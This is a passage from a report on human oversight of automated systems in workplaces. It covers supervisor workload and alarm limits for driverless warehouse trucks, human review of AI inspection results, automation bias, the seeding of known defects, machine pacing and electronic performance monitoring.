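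The evidence applies only weakly to the warehouse. The participants were students or military personnel supervising missiles, drones or aircraft in short simulations. The experiments measured mistakes and delays, so they don't show whether a person can be busy 70% of the time for eight hours a day, five days a week, without harm. The warehouse may also measure busy time differently from the researchers. Cummings and Mitchell include time spent perceiving and thinking, whereas the warehouse's log starts when the supervisor opens a request and leaves out time spent scanning the map. A supervisor at 66% according to the log could already be above 70% by the researchers' definition.

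Coventry University reported in 2025 that one remote supervisor could oversee five automated road vehicles efficiently without being overwhelmed. That is fewer than the warehouse's eight, but how many machines a person can oversee depends on how often they need help and for how long, so neither figure can simply be applied to the other setting.

Without better evidence, 70% is a reasonable ceiling to plan with. It leaves some time for scanning, and the queue lengthens quickly above it. The figure is too uncertain to justify moving from 8 trucks to 9 just because handling time has fallen by a few seconds.

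### Too little to do

If the manufacturer improved the trucks so each ran for 4 hours between requests, the fan-out formula would give a limit of 121 trucks per supervisor. A supervisor with the warehouse's 24 trucks would be busy about 20% of the time, and an upper limit on workload doesn't prevent a job from having so little to do.

In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) had participants supervise simulated vehicles for four hours at a time. The vehicles needed input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted for almost half of the time, and they became less able to focus on the task over the session.

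Distracted participants did not always perform poorly. The best performer paid attention most of the time, but the second-best scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of the session. That participant returned to the task at regular intervals and gave the automation just enough attention. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), a master's thesis from the same laboratory, also concluded that low workload does not necessarily reduce performance. Both studies are evidence against requiring every supervisor to be busy for a minimum share of the time.

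Hart's findings support giving supervisors something to do. Participants kept themselves much busier than the task required, and about equally busy however little they were asked to do. Busier participants did better at finding and destroying targets, but they also made it harder for the automation to track targets. A bored truck supervisor might similarly start rerouting trucks that were doing fine. The extra work should therefore be something that doesn't change the trucks' plans, such as checking loads by camera.

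Another remedy is to prompt the supervisor from time to time. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012), each participant completed one four-hour session with alerts and one without. The alerts seemed to help people who were distracted much of the time, but may not suit people who can concentrate for long periods. It therefore makes sense to let supervisors switch such prompts on and off.

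The warehouse could set a lower limit on workload at 30% of an hour. If a supervisor is busy for less than that, the software offers a short list of useful checks, and the supervisor decides when to do them. A quiet night with three trucks running would fall below the limit, at 27%. The 30% is a guess, which the site can adjust after testing the extra work.

### How many alarms are too many

Chemical plants had limits on alarms before warehouses had driverless trucks, and an accident in Wales shows why those limits matter. On Sunday 24 July 1994, a pipe gave way at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven and released about 20 tonnes of vapour and liquid, which exploded. According to Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire*, 26 people were injured and rebuilding cost about £48 million. More people would probably have been hurt on a day with more staff at the plant.

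HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists several causes. The control system showed a valve as open when it was shut. Staff had modified the plant without assessing the consequences. The screens gave operators no overview of the process. During the emergency, so many alarms sounded that operators responded less effectively. They also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. One lesson the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) drew is that a company should limit the total number of alarms to what the operator can effectively monitor.

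The best-known guidance on such limits is EEMUA 191, from a British-based association of companies that use industrial equipment. The association first published it in 1999 (PWE, *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems*, 2024). The current fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), adds material on remote sites. The American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 cover similar topics, and HSE lists the European version of IEC 62682 as relevant good practice.

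All three give 12 new alarms an hour as the most one operator can manage over the long term, according to Emerson, which sells control systems. They also cover "alarm floods", periods in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them, for example more than ten in ten minutes. IChemE defines a flood as ending only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

These limits have less scientific support than their precision suggests. Emerson says they rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees. That experience has some value because those companies run many control rooms, but it does not show that 12 alarms an hour are safe and 15 are not.

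It is also unclear how to apply the alarm limits to the trucks. A supervisor with 8 trucks gets about 20 requests an hour. If each request counted as an alarm, the limit of 12 an hour would allow only 4 trucks. But an alarm in a chemical plant interrupts an operator who is also running the process, while answering requests is most of the truck supervisor's job. It seems fairer to treat ordinary requests as work, covered by the limit on utilisation, and to keep "alarm" for warnings of danger or failure, such as a truck that has lost track of its position.

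The employer should then count time spent on alarms towards the 70% ceiling. With 8 trucks, requests take up 66% of the supervisor's time, and the ceiling leaves a little over 2 minutes an hour for everything else. If each alarm takes a minute, the supervisor can deal with two an hour on average. A site with more alarms has to remove their causes or give each supervisor fewer trucks.

Separating alarms from requests could let a manufacturer meet the limit by relabelling alarms as requests. The tester should sit beside the supervisor for a busy hour and count every message the supervisor must answer, however it is labelled. Any warning that somebody may be hurt counts as an alarm.

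### Time at the screen

The half-hour limit on watching the map suits quiet shifts, when the work is closest to Mackworth's clock test. Two other results are consistent with keeping turns short. In Hart's thesis, focused attention fell with each hour of the session, and Cummings and colleagues also saw a decline over four hours. Neither study compared turns of different lengths, so they cannot show whether 30 minutes is better than 45.

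On a busy shift, a supervisor who changed places every half hour would spend much of the time catching up. Frequent requests also interrupt monitoring. Lee and colleagues gave students breaks of 8 to 30 seconds and varied the stretches of work so that everyone was busy 90% of the time on average. Break length had no significant effect on errors, and errors did not build up from one stretch of work to the next. This gives some hope that a busy person can recover in the gaps between tasks. But each trial lasted no more than 20 minutes, and students could then rest for up to 5 minutes, so the results don't justify keeping a supervisor at the screen for a whole morning.

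The warehouse could start by limiting busy turns to 2 hours and check that limit in its four-hour simulator trial. If supervisors release more damaged pallets in the second hour than in the first, 2 hours is too long. If they do just as well in the fourth hour as in the first, the site could consider longer turns, but it should first check their ratings of effort and frustration.

These limits affect staff rosters as well as screen design. A quiet night shift with half-hour turns needs at least two qualified supervisors, unless the trucks stop during every break.

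### A set of limits for the warehouse

The site can now write down each limit and what happens when a supervisor reaches it. It should confirm the figures in a simulator trial like those NuScale ran for its reactor crews.

| Limit for one supervisor | Starting figure | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 8 | The software will not assign another |
| Time on requests and alarms | 70% in any hour | Two trucks move to a colleague or park |
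| Waiting requests | 3 at once | Colleagues get the overflow; two trucks park if nobody is free |
| Alarms | 2 an hour on average over a shift | The site removes causes or assigns fewer trucks from the next shift |
| Alarm flood | More than 10 in 10 minutes | Trucks in the affected zone stop |
| Too little activity | Less than 30% busy over an hour | The software offers useful checks |
| Continuous watching | 30 minutes when quiet, 2 hours when busy | A colleague takes over or the trucks stop |

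A supervisor who averages 66% will go above 70% in many hours because requests arrive unevenly, so the software would often have to move or park trucks. If this happens on most shifts, the employer should plan for 7 trucks per supervisor, which lowers the average to 59%.

### How the system sheds load

In engineering, load shedding means dropping part of a system's work to keep the whole system from failing. In the warehouse, this means taking trucks away from an overloaded supervisor without creating a new danger.

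When the software chooses a truck to park, the truck should finish its delivery and then wait in a free bay, as it would if nobody answered a request. Parking two of eight trucks cuts the supervisor's average load from 66% to 52%, but it doesn't clear requests that are already waiting. A colleague still has to help clear those, and if no colleague is free, the stalled trucks have to wait.

The software needs a rule for when to reduce the supervisor's workload. Lee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation that adapt to workload. Closed-loop automation measures something about the person, such as their heartbeat or performance, and adjusts the work to match. Open-loop automation predicts overload from the state of the system, without measuring the person.

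The 70% rule depends on how long the supervisor spends on each request. A supervisor who releases trucks without looking at the camera view will therefore seem less busy, and the software could assign the most trucks to the person who checks them least. The limits on trucks and alarms avoid this problem, but the limit on waiting requests avoids it only partly, because careless work also shortens the queue. The employer should therefore never let the software give anyone more trucks for working quickly.

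The software should also start and stop shedding at different levels, as the definition of an alarm flood does. If it parked two trucks at three waiting requests and brought them back at two, the trucks would keep going in and out of the bay. A better rule is to bring them back one at a time, after the supervisor has had no waiting requests for 10 minutes. Supervisors should be able to delay a truck's return if they are still dealing with the cause of the trouble.

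Parking trucks reduces output, and a manager with an order to fill will want them running again. HSE listed the attempt to keep the unit running among the causes of the Milford Haven accident. The software should therefore park trucks without needing anyone's approval. If a manager overrides it, the system should record who did so and why, and a second qualified supervisor should take over the extra trucks.

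To test this, an assessor stops five trucks at once on a busy shift by giving them pallets with unreadable labels. The system passes if it offers the overflow to a colleague within a minute and if any trucks it parks stay clear of fire exits. The assessor then repeats the test when no colleague is available. Two of the supervisor's other trucks should park by themselves, and the supervisor should be able to clear all five requests without skipping any camera checks.

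## Human checks on AI inspection and recommendations

Limits on trucks and requests give a supervisor time to look at the camera view before releasing a truck, but they may still miss a damaged pallet. Researchers have mostly studied this kind of checking with pictures, so product inspection is the industrial job closest to their experiments.

### From camera to scrap bin

A camera photographs the part, and a model turns the picture into a score. Software compares the score with a threshold and passes or rejects the part. An inspector reviews some or all of these results. The part is then shipped to the customer, repaired or scrapped. Developers may use the inspector's decision to train the next version of the model.

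Dust or a change in lighting can spoil the camera's image before the model scores it. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026) describes an ultrasound trial in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients, and the AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. A factory camera is steadier than a handheld probe, but an inspector who sees only its images cannot find a fault outside the frame.

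Choosing the threshold means trading missed defects against wasted parts. In the Siemens experiment, a score below 90 meant a suspected defect. Based on the rates Senoner and colleagues report, the model missed 2 of the 28 defective circuit boards at this threshold and wrongly rejected 3 of the 172 good ones. A higher threshold might have caught the two missed boards but would probably have rejected more good ones.

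Factories also differ in what the inspector reviews. The Siemens inspectors judged every image. On an injection-moulding line in *Managing human-AI collaborations within Industry 5.0 scenarios via knowledge graphs*, the software prompts an operator to double-check only the parts that the model rejects or classifies with low confidence.

If an inspector accepts a wrong AI result and developers treat that decision as correct when training the next model, that model can learn the error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bias in the Loop* that this cycle can occur wherever people correct AI labels that later become training data.

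### Five defects among 9,905 parts

Suppose a factory makes 10,000 parts, of which 100 are defective, and the model catches 95 of those. If it wrongly rejects no good parts, it passes 9,905 parts, of which 5 (about 0.05%) are defective. An inspector who looks at each passed part for 3 seconds needs 8.3 hours, which is more than a full shift without a break. At the 5 seconds that Siemens inspectors typically spent, the check would take almost 14 hours.

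The factory could instead have the inspector review only the 5% of passed parts that the model is least certain about. Reviewing these 495 parts takes 25 minutes. If three of the five defective parts scored just above the threshold, the inspector has a chance of finding those three.

Sending the inspector only the parts the model is unsure about saves a lot of time, but the inspector never sees the parts it gets wrong with high confidence. Suppose a supplier changes its solder and the new joints crack in a way the training pictures didn't show. The model may pass every cracked board with a score of 99, so none reaches the inspector.

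Checking a random sample of passed parts helps with this problem. If the new crack affects 1% of them, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one cracked part and takes 15 minutes to check. The same sample would include one of the five ordinary missed defects only about once in seven days. Sampling is therefore useful for discovering a new weakness in the model, but not for catching individual bad parts.

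### Rare defects are easier to miss

Checking all 9,905 parts would not reliably find the five defects either. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the best-known experiment, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. An inspector on a long shift may also suffer from the vigilance decrement, a separate effect in which detection falls as a person keeps watching.

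*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate two possible reasons people miss rare targets: they might become worse at telling a target from its background, or they might demand more evidence before they report one. Rarity greatly increased the evidence people demanded (by 1.8 standard deviations) but had no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets apart from the background. In a factory, this would mean that an inspector can see a faint crack as well as ever but is more likely to dismiss it as a scratch, because nearly every mark so far has been harmless.

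The effect was no smaller among professional radiologists and baggage screeners than among novices, so experience is unlikely to protect an inspector from it. The size of the effect is less certain, because smaller studies reported larger effects, which suggests that journals published striking results more readily. Most of the experiments used targets in 2% to 5% of pictures and few went below 1%, so we can't tell from them what happens at 0.05%.

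If the inspector missed 30% of the defects, the check would find 3.5 of the five on average. If the same inspector wrongly rejected 1% of good parts, the factory would also lose 99 good parts. The factory has to decide whether finding 3.5 defects is worth losing 99 good parts and a day of somebody's work. The trade-off gets worse with a better model, because if the model catches 99 defects out of 100, the inspector has one defective part to find among 9,901.

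### Agreeing too easily

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how automation bias, or relying too much on a machine's output, can make a person miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or act on wrong advice. An inspector who checks parts the model has passed is mainly at risk of missing defects, because the model flagged none of those parts.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, they changed from wrong to right 29 times and from right to wrong 38 times. The changes from right to wrong, which reflect bias towards the AI's advice, occurred in about 7% of assessments and slightly outnumbered the corrections. Time pressure did not make such changes more common, but it did make the experts' estimates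 less accurate.

People may also be less willing to correct a machine. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh mark if they believed an AI had given it.

To test what makes people accept AI errors, Beck and colleagues had 2,784 online workers check emission figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Some workers only had to mark wrong figures, while others also had to type in the right ones. Those with the extra step let more errors through but also marked fewer correct figures as wrong, so their accuracy was no lower (68% against 66%). A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

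The kind of error mattered more than any of these. Workers caught 82% of misspelt numbers but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. A factory should expect its inspectors to have the same difficulty with a board that looks perfect but carries the wrong component.

Studies of online workers may overstate automation bias, because these workers do many small tasks quickly and have no stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared 13 studies and found much weaker signs of automation bias, or none, when experts did a task from their own work.

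The Siemens inspectors were experts of this kind, and their main fault was overruling the model when it was right, the opposite of automation bias. Those who saw only the score found 82.0% of the defective boards, while the model alone found 92.9%. The published percentages imply that these inspectors passed, on average, more than four of the 26 defective boards that the model had correctly flagged, and that inspectors with the heatmap passed nearly two.

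That result comes from a 2021 trial in which 14% of the boards were defective, so it is weak evidence about inspectors who see one defect in 2,000 parts. Heatmaps also may not help in every setting. When the same team gave 113 radiologists chest X-rays to judge, those with a heatmap overruled 51% of the AI's mistakes, while those without one overruled 58%. The heatmap may have made some of the AI's mistakes more convincing.

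*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a newer trial on a live production line at a Silverline factory, where a robot arm with a camera checks kitchen appliances. The time to check each unit fell from 82 to 61 seconds. Eye-tracking showed that operators looked at the component 82% less often, which the paper treats as a lighter visual workload. It could equally mean that they had stopped checking, and the factory would need to count missed defects to find out. Several operators said they felt less engaged when the robot took over part of the task, and were cautious about leaving quality decisions to the AI.

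### Planting known defects

A factory can find out how much its inspectors miss by planting parts it knows are defective, a practice called seeding. The damaged pallets in the warehouse's simulator trial serve this purpose. Airports do this every day with software that inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener straight afterwards that the image was false.

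Seeding also makes defects less rare, which may help inspectors find the real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T or O among similar letters, with planted targets in some of the displays. In one experiment, planting targets raised the share of real targets that students found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. An earlier paper, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, lists seven attempts to weaken the low-prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, but they increased false alarms.

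However, when every planted target was a T, the students became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Eye-tracking in a later experiment showed that this was because people looked first at shapes that resembled the target planted most often. Planting only missing components in a factory may therefore not help inspectors find cracks. Factories also cannot plant types of defect they have not yet discovered.

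The number of planted defects also matters. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, planted displays made up at least a sixth of all displays. Adding 100 defective parts to the 9,905 would raise the share of defects only to about 1%, the level at which people in Wolfe's experiment missed 30% of targets. Reaching 10% would take about 1,100 planted parts and 55 more minutes of checking. If the inspector reviews only the 495 least certain parts, 55 planted parts are enough to reach 10%, and checking them takes less than 3 minutes.

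Even a small number can measure an inspector's performance, within limits. If an inspector finds 90 of 100 planted defects, the estimated detection rate *p* is 0.9, and the usual 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) ≈ 0.06

The true rate could therefore be between about 84% and 96%. Halving this margin of error takes four times as many planted parts. If a colleague finds 84 of 100, the difference between the two inspectors may be due to chance, so ranking inspectors on such figures would partly reflect luck.

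Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every picture made the low-prevalence effect larger, perhaps because nearly all of it confirms that there was nothing to find. But Becker and colleagues recommend feedback on planted targets, since a person who misses one and never learns of it will keep thinking that targets are rare. To account for both, the factory can give inspectors immediate feedback only on planted parts.

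Seeding adds work, partly because someone must make sure that no planted part reaches a customer. Showing a stored picture of a defective part avoids that risk, as long as the inspector works from a screen. Adding a second inspector may be as worthwhile as seeding. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cancers did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

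Inspectors may object that planted defects are a trick, and they will have good reason if the company uses the results against them. Airports already send screeners to remedial training if their monthly score falls below a standard. An inspector who fears discipline has a reason to reject anything doubtful, which raises the score but wastes good parts. The factory should announce that it plants defects, agree with workers' representatives on how it will use the results, and give individual results only to the inspector and a trainer. Managers need the team's score. If it falls, they should check the lighting, the pace and the length of turns before looking for a careless inspector.

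### Does the person improve the result?

Vaccaro and colleagues' *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) analysed 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), which summarises the findings, the combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task. When the AI was better, adding a person usually lowered performance. Working together led to losses in making decisions and gains in creating content.

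*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a much larger update, reports a similar result for newer systems. Across 1,955 comparisons, people with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 in the 2024 analysis. Results varied widely between studies, so the average does not predict the result in a particular factory. Still, a company that claims its inspectors make a good model better needs evidence for that claim.

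Experiments may underestimate how well people can work with AI because participants rarely get the chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most had not told participants whether their decisions were right. People who received both explanations and this feedback tended to do better with the AI than either did alone, while those who received explanations without feedback tended to do worse. The comparison is between different studies, so something other than feedback may explain the difference.

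At Siemens, inspectors with the heatmap were more accurate than the model but found about the same share of defects (93.0% against 92.9%). They were more accurate because they approved good boards that the model had wrongly rejected. They noticed nearly all the defects that the model missed, but they also approved about as many defective boards that it had caught.

A different rule for combining the two judgements might have kept that gain. Suppose a second person had to examine any board that either the model or the inspector rejected before it could go to the customer. On the Siemens figures, about 99% of the defective boards would have reached this second check. That estimate depends on only two boards that the model missed, and inspectors might check less carefully if they knew a colleague would check after them. Still, the estimate suggests that a factory should look at who can overrule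 whom before concluding that inspectors add nothing.

If a missed defect could injure somebody, the factory should not rely on a person checking the same picture the model used. An electrical test of the finished board can find faults that the picture does not show.

### Feeling responsible

Companies also keep people in the loop so that somebody is responsible for the decision. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) examined how software that helps an overseer affects this responsibility. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each situation had six possible actions, and people had up to seven seconds to choose one. An AI greyed out unsuitable actions, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. In the last situation, every action led to a crash.

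People with only one action to select felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. They also felt that they had known less and had done less to cause it. These feelings did not differ significantly among people with two, four or six actions. The single-action group made the most accurate decisions, as expected when the AI leaves only the right answer, and accuracy did not differ among the other groups. Everyone could refuse all the actions offered, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

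A designer can therefore remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as a real choice remains. Faas and colleagues warn against pseudo-choices, which look like alternatives but could not resolve the situation. An inspector's "reject" button becomes a pseudo-choice if rejecting a part means filling in a form while the line keeps moving.

The participants were not professional overseers, and their decisions had no real consequences. The study measured how responsible people felt, not whether those who felt more responsible checked more carefully. An employer might be tempted to add a second button so that operators feel answerable for results they cannot change. Faas and colleagues say it would be unreasonable to hold a person responsible under such conditions.

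### Approval, time and disagreement

The consequences of an error should determine which outputs need a person's approval. On the inspection line, a reasonable starting point is for an inspector to review the 5% of passed parts that the model is least certain about, plus 300 random passed parts, in every shift. After a change to the model, the camera or the product, inspectors should check far more parts until they know where the model now fails. A part the model has rejected goes to a customer only if two people agree to release it. Recommended actions that are hard to undo, such as a grid plan that disconnects a line, need individual approval.

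The factory should use a trial to set the time per part. It can plant the same kinds of defect in batches that inspectors check at 3, 5 and 10 seconds per part, then choose the shortest time at which they find as many defects as they do at 10 seconds. The average time per part should not fall below this, and inspectors must be able to set a doubtful part aside without holding up the line. At Siemens, 6 of 56 workers did not finish 200 images in the 35 minutes allowed, although the average worker needed about half that time, so a target based on the average would be too tight for some people. The factory can then calculate the number of parts per shift from the time per part and the limits on continuous watching.

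Disagreeing with the AI should take no more effort than agreeing. Approving and rejecting should each take one press, and any explanation should come later, away from the line. Inspectors should also sometimes judge a part before they see the AI's result. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* notes that people rely too heavily on an AI's marks, especially when they appear from the start. Judging first takes longer, so the factory could require it for one part in ten. The truck supervisor could likewise say whether a pallet looks damaged before the screen shows the truck's assessment.

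Telling inspectors that the model catches 95% of defects may make them worse at judging when to trust it. In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, people without medical training searched 200 mammograms, 12 of which showed a cancer, and made worse decisions when they knew how accurate the detection software was. Showing inspectors examples of defects the model misses is probably more useful than a percentage, though the factory should test that too.

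The requirement for the inspection line could read:

The quality manager must ensure that inspectors find at least 90% of planted defects. The test must include at least 400 planted defects per month across the team, covering every known type. For one part in ten, the software must record the inspector's own judgement, the AI's result and the final decision. If inspectors find fewer than 90% of the planted defects, or if they change more right judgements to wrong than wrong to right after seeing the AI's result, the manager must, within a week, give them more time per part or change the screen, and then repeat the test. Nobody may use the results to discipline individual inspectors or set their pay.

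With 400 planted defects, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way, so a team that scores 90% may really catch only 87% of defects. A factory that needs to be sure of 90% has to set the pass mark at about 93%.

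## Systems that set the pace of work or monitor the worker

A factory can find out how many seconds an inspector needs per part, but the inspector benefits only if the line allows that time. Many lines use machine pacing, which means that a machine (such as a conveyor) or software sets the speed of work instead of the worker.

Everyone on a conveyor line can see how fast it moves, so they can tell when a manager speeds it up. Software can pace each worker separately. As soon as a warehouse picker scans an item, a handheld scanner might show the next shelf and the seconds allowed to walk there. The software can cut that allowance by a second overnight without anyone noticing. It also records how long each person takes.

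Software that sets the pace of people's work is a form of algorithmic management, the use of complex digital systems or AI to manage workers. *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (Bowdler, Lahti and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has spread rapidly from platform work to logistics, retail and healthcare. *The algorithmic management paradox* (Lu, 2026) notes that such systems can make coordination faster and more consistent but redistribute workers' discretion unevenly. The truck supervisor, for example, may be free to choose how to check a load but not when. In the same warehouse, the trucks also set the pace for the packers, who unload each pallet as it arrives.

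### Stress hormones in a sawmill

The best-known evidence on machine pacing comes from a Swedish sawmill. *Social Psychological and Neuroendocrine Stress Reactions in Highly Mechanised Work* (Gunn Johansson, Gunnar Aronsson and Bengt Lindström, 1978) compared 14 workers whose machines set the pace with 10 others at the mill, such as maintenance staff, who had more freedom. The first group sawed, edged or graded timber, so they had to judge pieces of wood in quick succession without leaving their stations. The researchers measured stress hormones in urine samples from both groups.

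The machine-paced workers produced more adrenaline than the other group, and their levels rose towards the end of the shift while the other group's fell. The machine-paced workers also had more psychosomatic complaints and were absent more often. The late rise is a concern because someone who finishes work with raised adrenaline may need much of the evening to recover.

The study had only 24 participants. The machine-paced work was also more repetitive and kept people in one spot, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from pacing alone. Joseph Hurrell's 1985 survey of more than 5,000 US postal workers found worse moods among those at machine-paced letter sorters than among colleagues with unpaced work. This is stronger evidence of a link, though it also compares people in different jobs.

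### Working at a robot's speed

A cobot sets the pace if it offers the next part before the technician has finished the last one. It also moves close to the technician's body, which can be stressful. In *Assessment of Operator Stress Induced by Robot Collaboration in Assembly* (2010), Tamio Arai, Ryu Kato and Marina Fujita measured the skin's electrical response in people working with a robot arm. Their results suggested keeping the arm more than 2 metres from the worker and its speed below 500 millimetres a second. A cobot cannot hand over a part from 2 metres away, so a designer mostly has to rely on limiting its speed.

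In *Multimodal Assessment of Cognitive Workload Using Neural, Subjective and Behavioural Measures in Smart Factory Settings*, Zakeri and colleagues (2023) varied the complexity of a task, the cobot's speed and the weight the cobot carried. Complexity and speed affected mental workload more than weight did.

These experiments were short. Over weeks, people may get used to a fast arm or find it more tiring. People also differ, so no single speed will suit everyone. It is reasonable to require that the technician can slow the arm at any time, with one hand and without asking permission, and that the arm keeps that speed until the technician raises it. A tester can ask technicians to slow the arm in the middle of a busy shift and check that it responds within a second. The tester should also check how often people use the control on ordinary days. If nobody uses it, the line may leave them no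 time to work more slowly.

### Room to fall behind

Suppose the cobot delivers a part every 60 seconds and the technician needs 55 seconds on average. Some parts take 70 seconds, and if the next part has nowhere to wait, each of these makes the technician late. A buffer, which is a rack or stretch of conveyor that holds parts between two stations, lets quick parts make up for slow ones. With space for five parts before the station and a stock of five finished parts after it, the technician can stop for 5 minutes without holding up the cobot or the next station.

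The technician then has to catch up while new parts keep arriving:

time to catch up = waiting parts ÷ (parts finished per minute − parts arriving per minute)

The technician finishes about 1.09 parts a minute and the cobot delivers 1, so clearing a backlog of five parts takes 55 minutes of uninterrupted work. If the cobot delivered a part every 66 seconds instead, the technician would catch up after the same pause in 25 minutes. A buffer therefore helps much more if the line has some slack. The requirement could be that a technician working at their normal speed clears the backlog within 30 minutes after an unplanned 5-minute pause ends. The tester stages the pause and times the recovery.

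Employers should calculate work targets from the time that remains after breaks, and the software should stop the clock during breaks. If a warehouse packer takes 6 minutes to unload a pallet, a manager might set a target of 80 pallets for an eight-hour shift. But the shift includes a 30-minute meal, two 15-minute rests, 10 minutes of walking to and from the break room, and perhaps 15 minutes for water and the toilet. That leaves 395 minutes, enough for 65 pallets. To reach 80, the packer would have to work more than 20% faster or skip breaks.

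The timing of breaks also matters. For *Understanding and Modeling Perceived Cognitive and Physical Strain Dynamics*, Wang, Xiao and Mueller (2026) ran a controlled experiment on building with robots, in which people alternated work and rest and repeatedly reported how much effort they felt. Mental strain rose in a straight line during work but fell along a curve during rest, so the first minutes of a break may bring the most relief.

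An invented example shows what that could mean for the packers. Suppose strain rises half a point per minute of work, and every 5 minutes of rest halves it. With one 20-minute break in the middle of four hours' work, strain peaks at about 64. With the same rest split into two evenly spaced 10-minute breaks, it peaks at about 53. The experiment supports the general form of this calculation but not the figures. A warehouse could try both patterns and compare its packers' ratings.

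### What monitoring does to stress and output

Software that times each task also produces a record of each worker. Researchers call this electronic performance monitoring, the use of technology to observe, record and analyse how people do their jobs.

Electronic monitoring seems to make workers somewhat more stressed. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022), a meta-analysis of 70 samples, reports a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If an employer monitored half its workers, a correlation of that size would mean the average monitored worker was more stressed than about 59% of the unmonitored workers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) puts the correlation at 0.19, after correcting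 for imprecise measurement.

Laboratory studies may miss the effect of monitoring on stress. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between the two in real workplaces and 0.00 in laboratories. In one of the laboratory experiments they mention, students put wooden pegs in a box for 5 minutes. A student in that experiment has little reason to fear the results, unlike a packer whose job may depend on them.

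Employers monitor people mostly to improve performance, but the evidence that it works has weakened. Carroll (2006) supported the view that monitoring is associated with better performance, and the 2020 analysis still found a small correlation with task performance (0.11). Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of −0.01. The later published version of the 2020 analysis, *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023), found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Siegel's team also found slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting time, among monitored workers (0.09), although employers often introduce monitoring to prevent such behaviour.

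How and why employers monitor workers makes some difference. In the 2020 analysis, monitoring for safety or administrative reasons was associated with better task performance (0.20), while monitoring without a stated purpose was not (−0.05). Workers also had better attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. But stress was higher with monitoring for every purpose studied. No study of monitoring for training had measured stress, so it is too early to say that this kind is harmless.

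Performance targets may make monitoring less bearable. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction of −0.25 when workers had targets and −0.08 when they did not. HRD's *Is employee monitoring effective?* describes a workplace where workers who scored badly could be paired with a coach to practise working faster. A pick rate of 100% had once been a goal there, but workers said they could now be disciplined for missing it.

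Surprisingly, monitoring correlated with stress at 0.27 when the system gave workers feedback and at −0.02 when it did not. The overseers in Faas and colleagues' workshops wanted feedback, but about the AI and the effects of their own work. A supervisor may welcome learning that a truck they stopped had a cracked pallet, but dislike a score that compares their speed with a colleague's. Another possible explanation for the higher correlation is that the studies with feedback involved different jobs.

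Half the studies in Siegel's analysis date from 2009 or earlier, and most workplace studies in this field are about call centres. Newer evidence from a broad European sample supports the same conclusion. *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems* reports a weak but consistent link between these functions and health problems, even after allowing for well-known causes of stress at work. Of these functions, monitoring seemed to matter most. The link may not be causal, because workers reported their own health and employers may monitor jobs that were already unhealthy. PEROSH (2025), a report from a network of European safety institutes, gives an explanation close to Karasek's, that algorithmic management increases workload and time pressure while reducing workers' control and contact with colleagues.

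### Sensing the operator's state

Some systems monitor a worker's body or behaviour instead of their output, and change the task if the worker seems overloaded. *A Vision-Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues* (Xiong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for people who assemble a gearbox with a robot arm.

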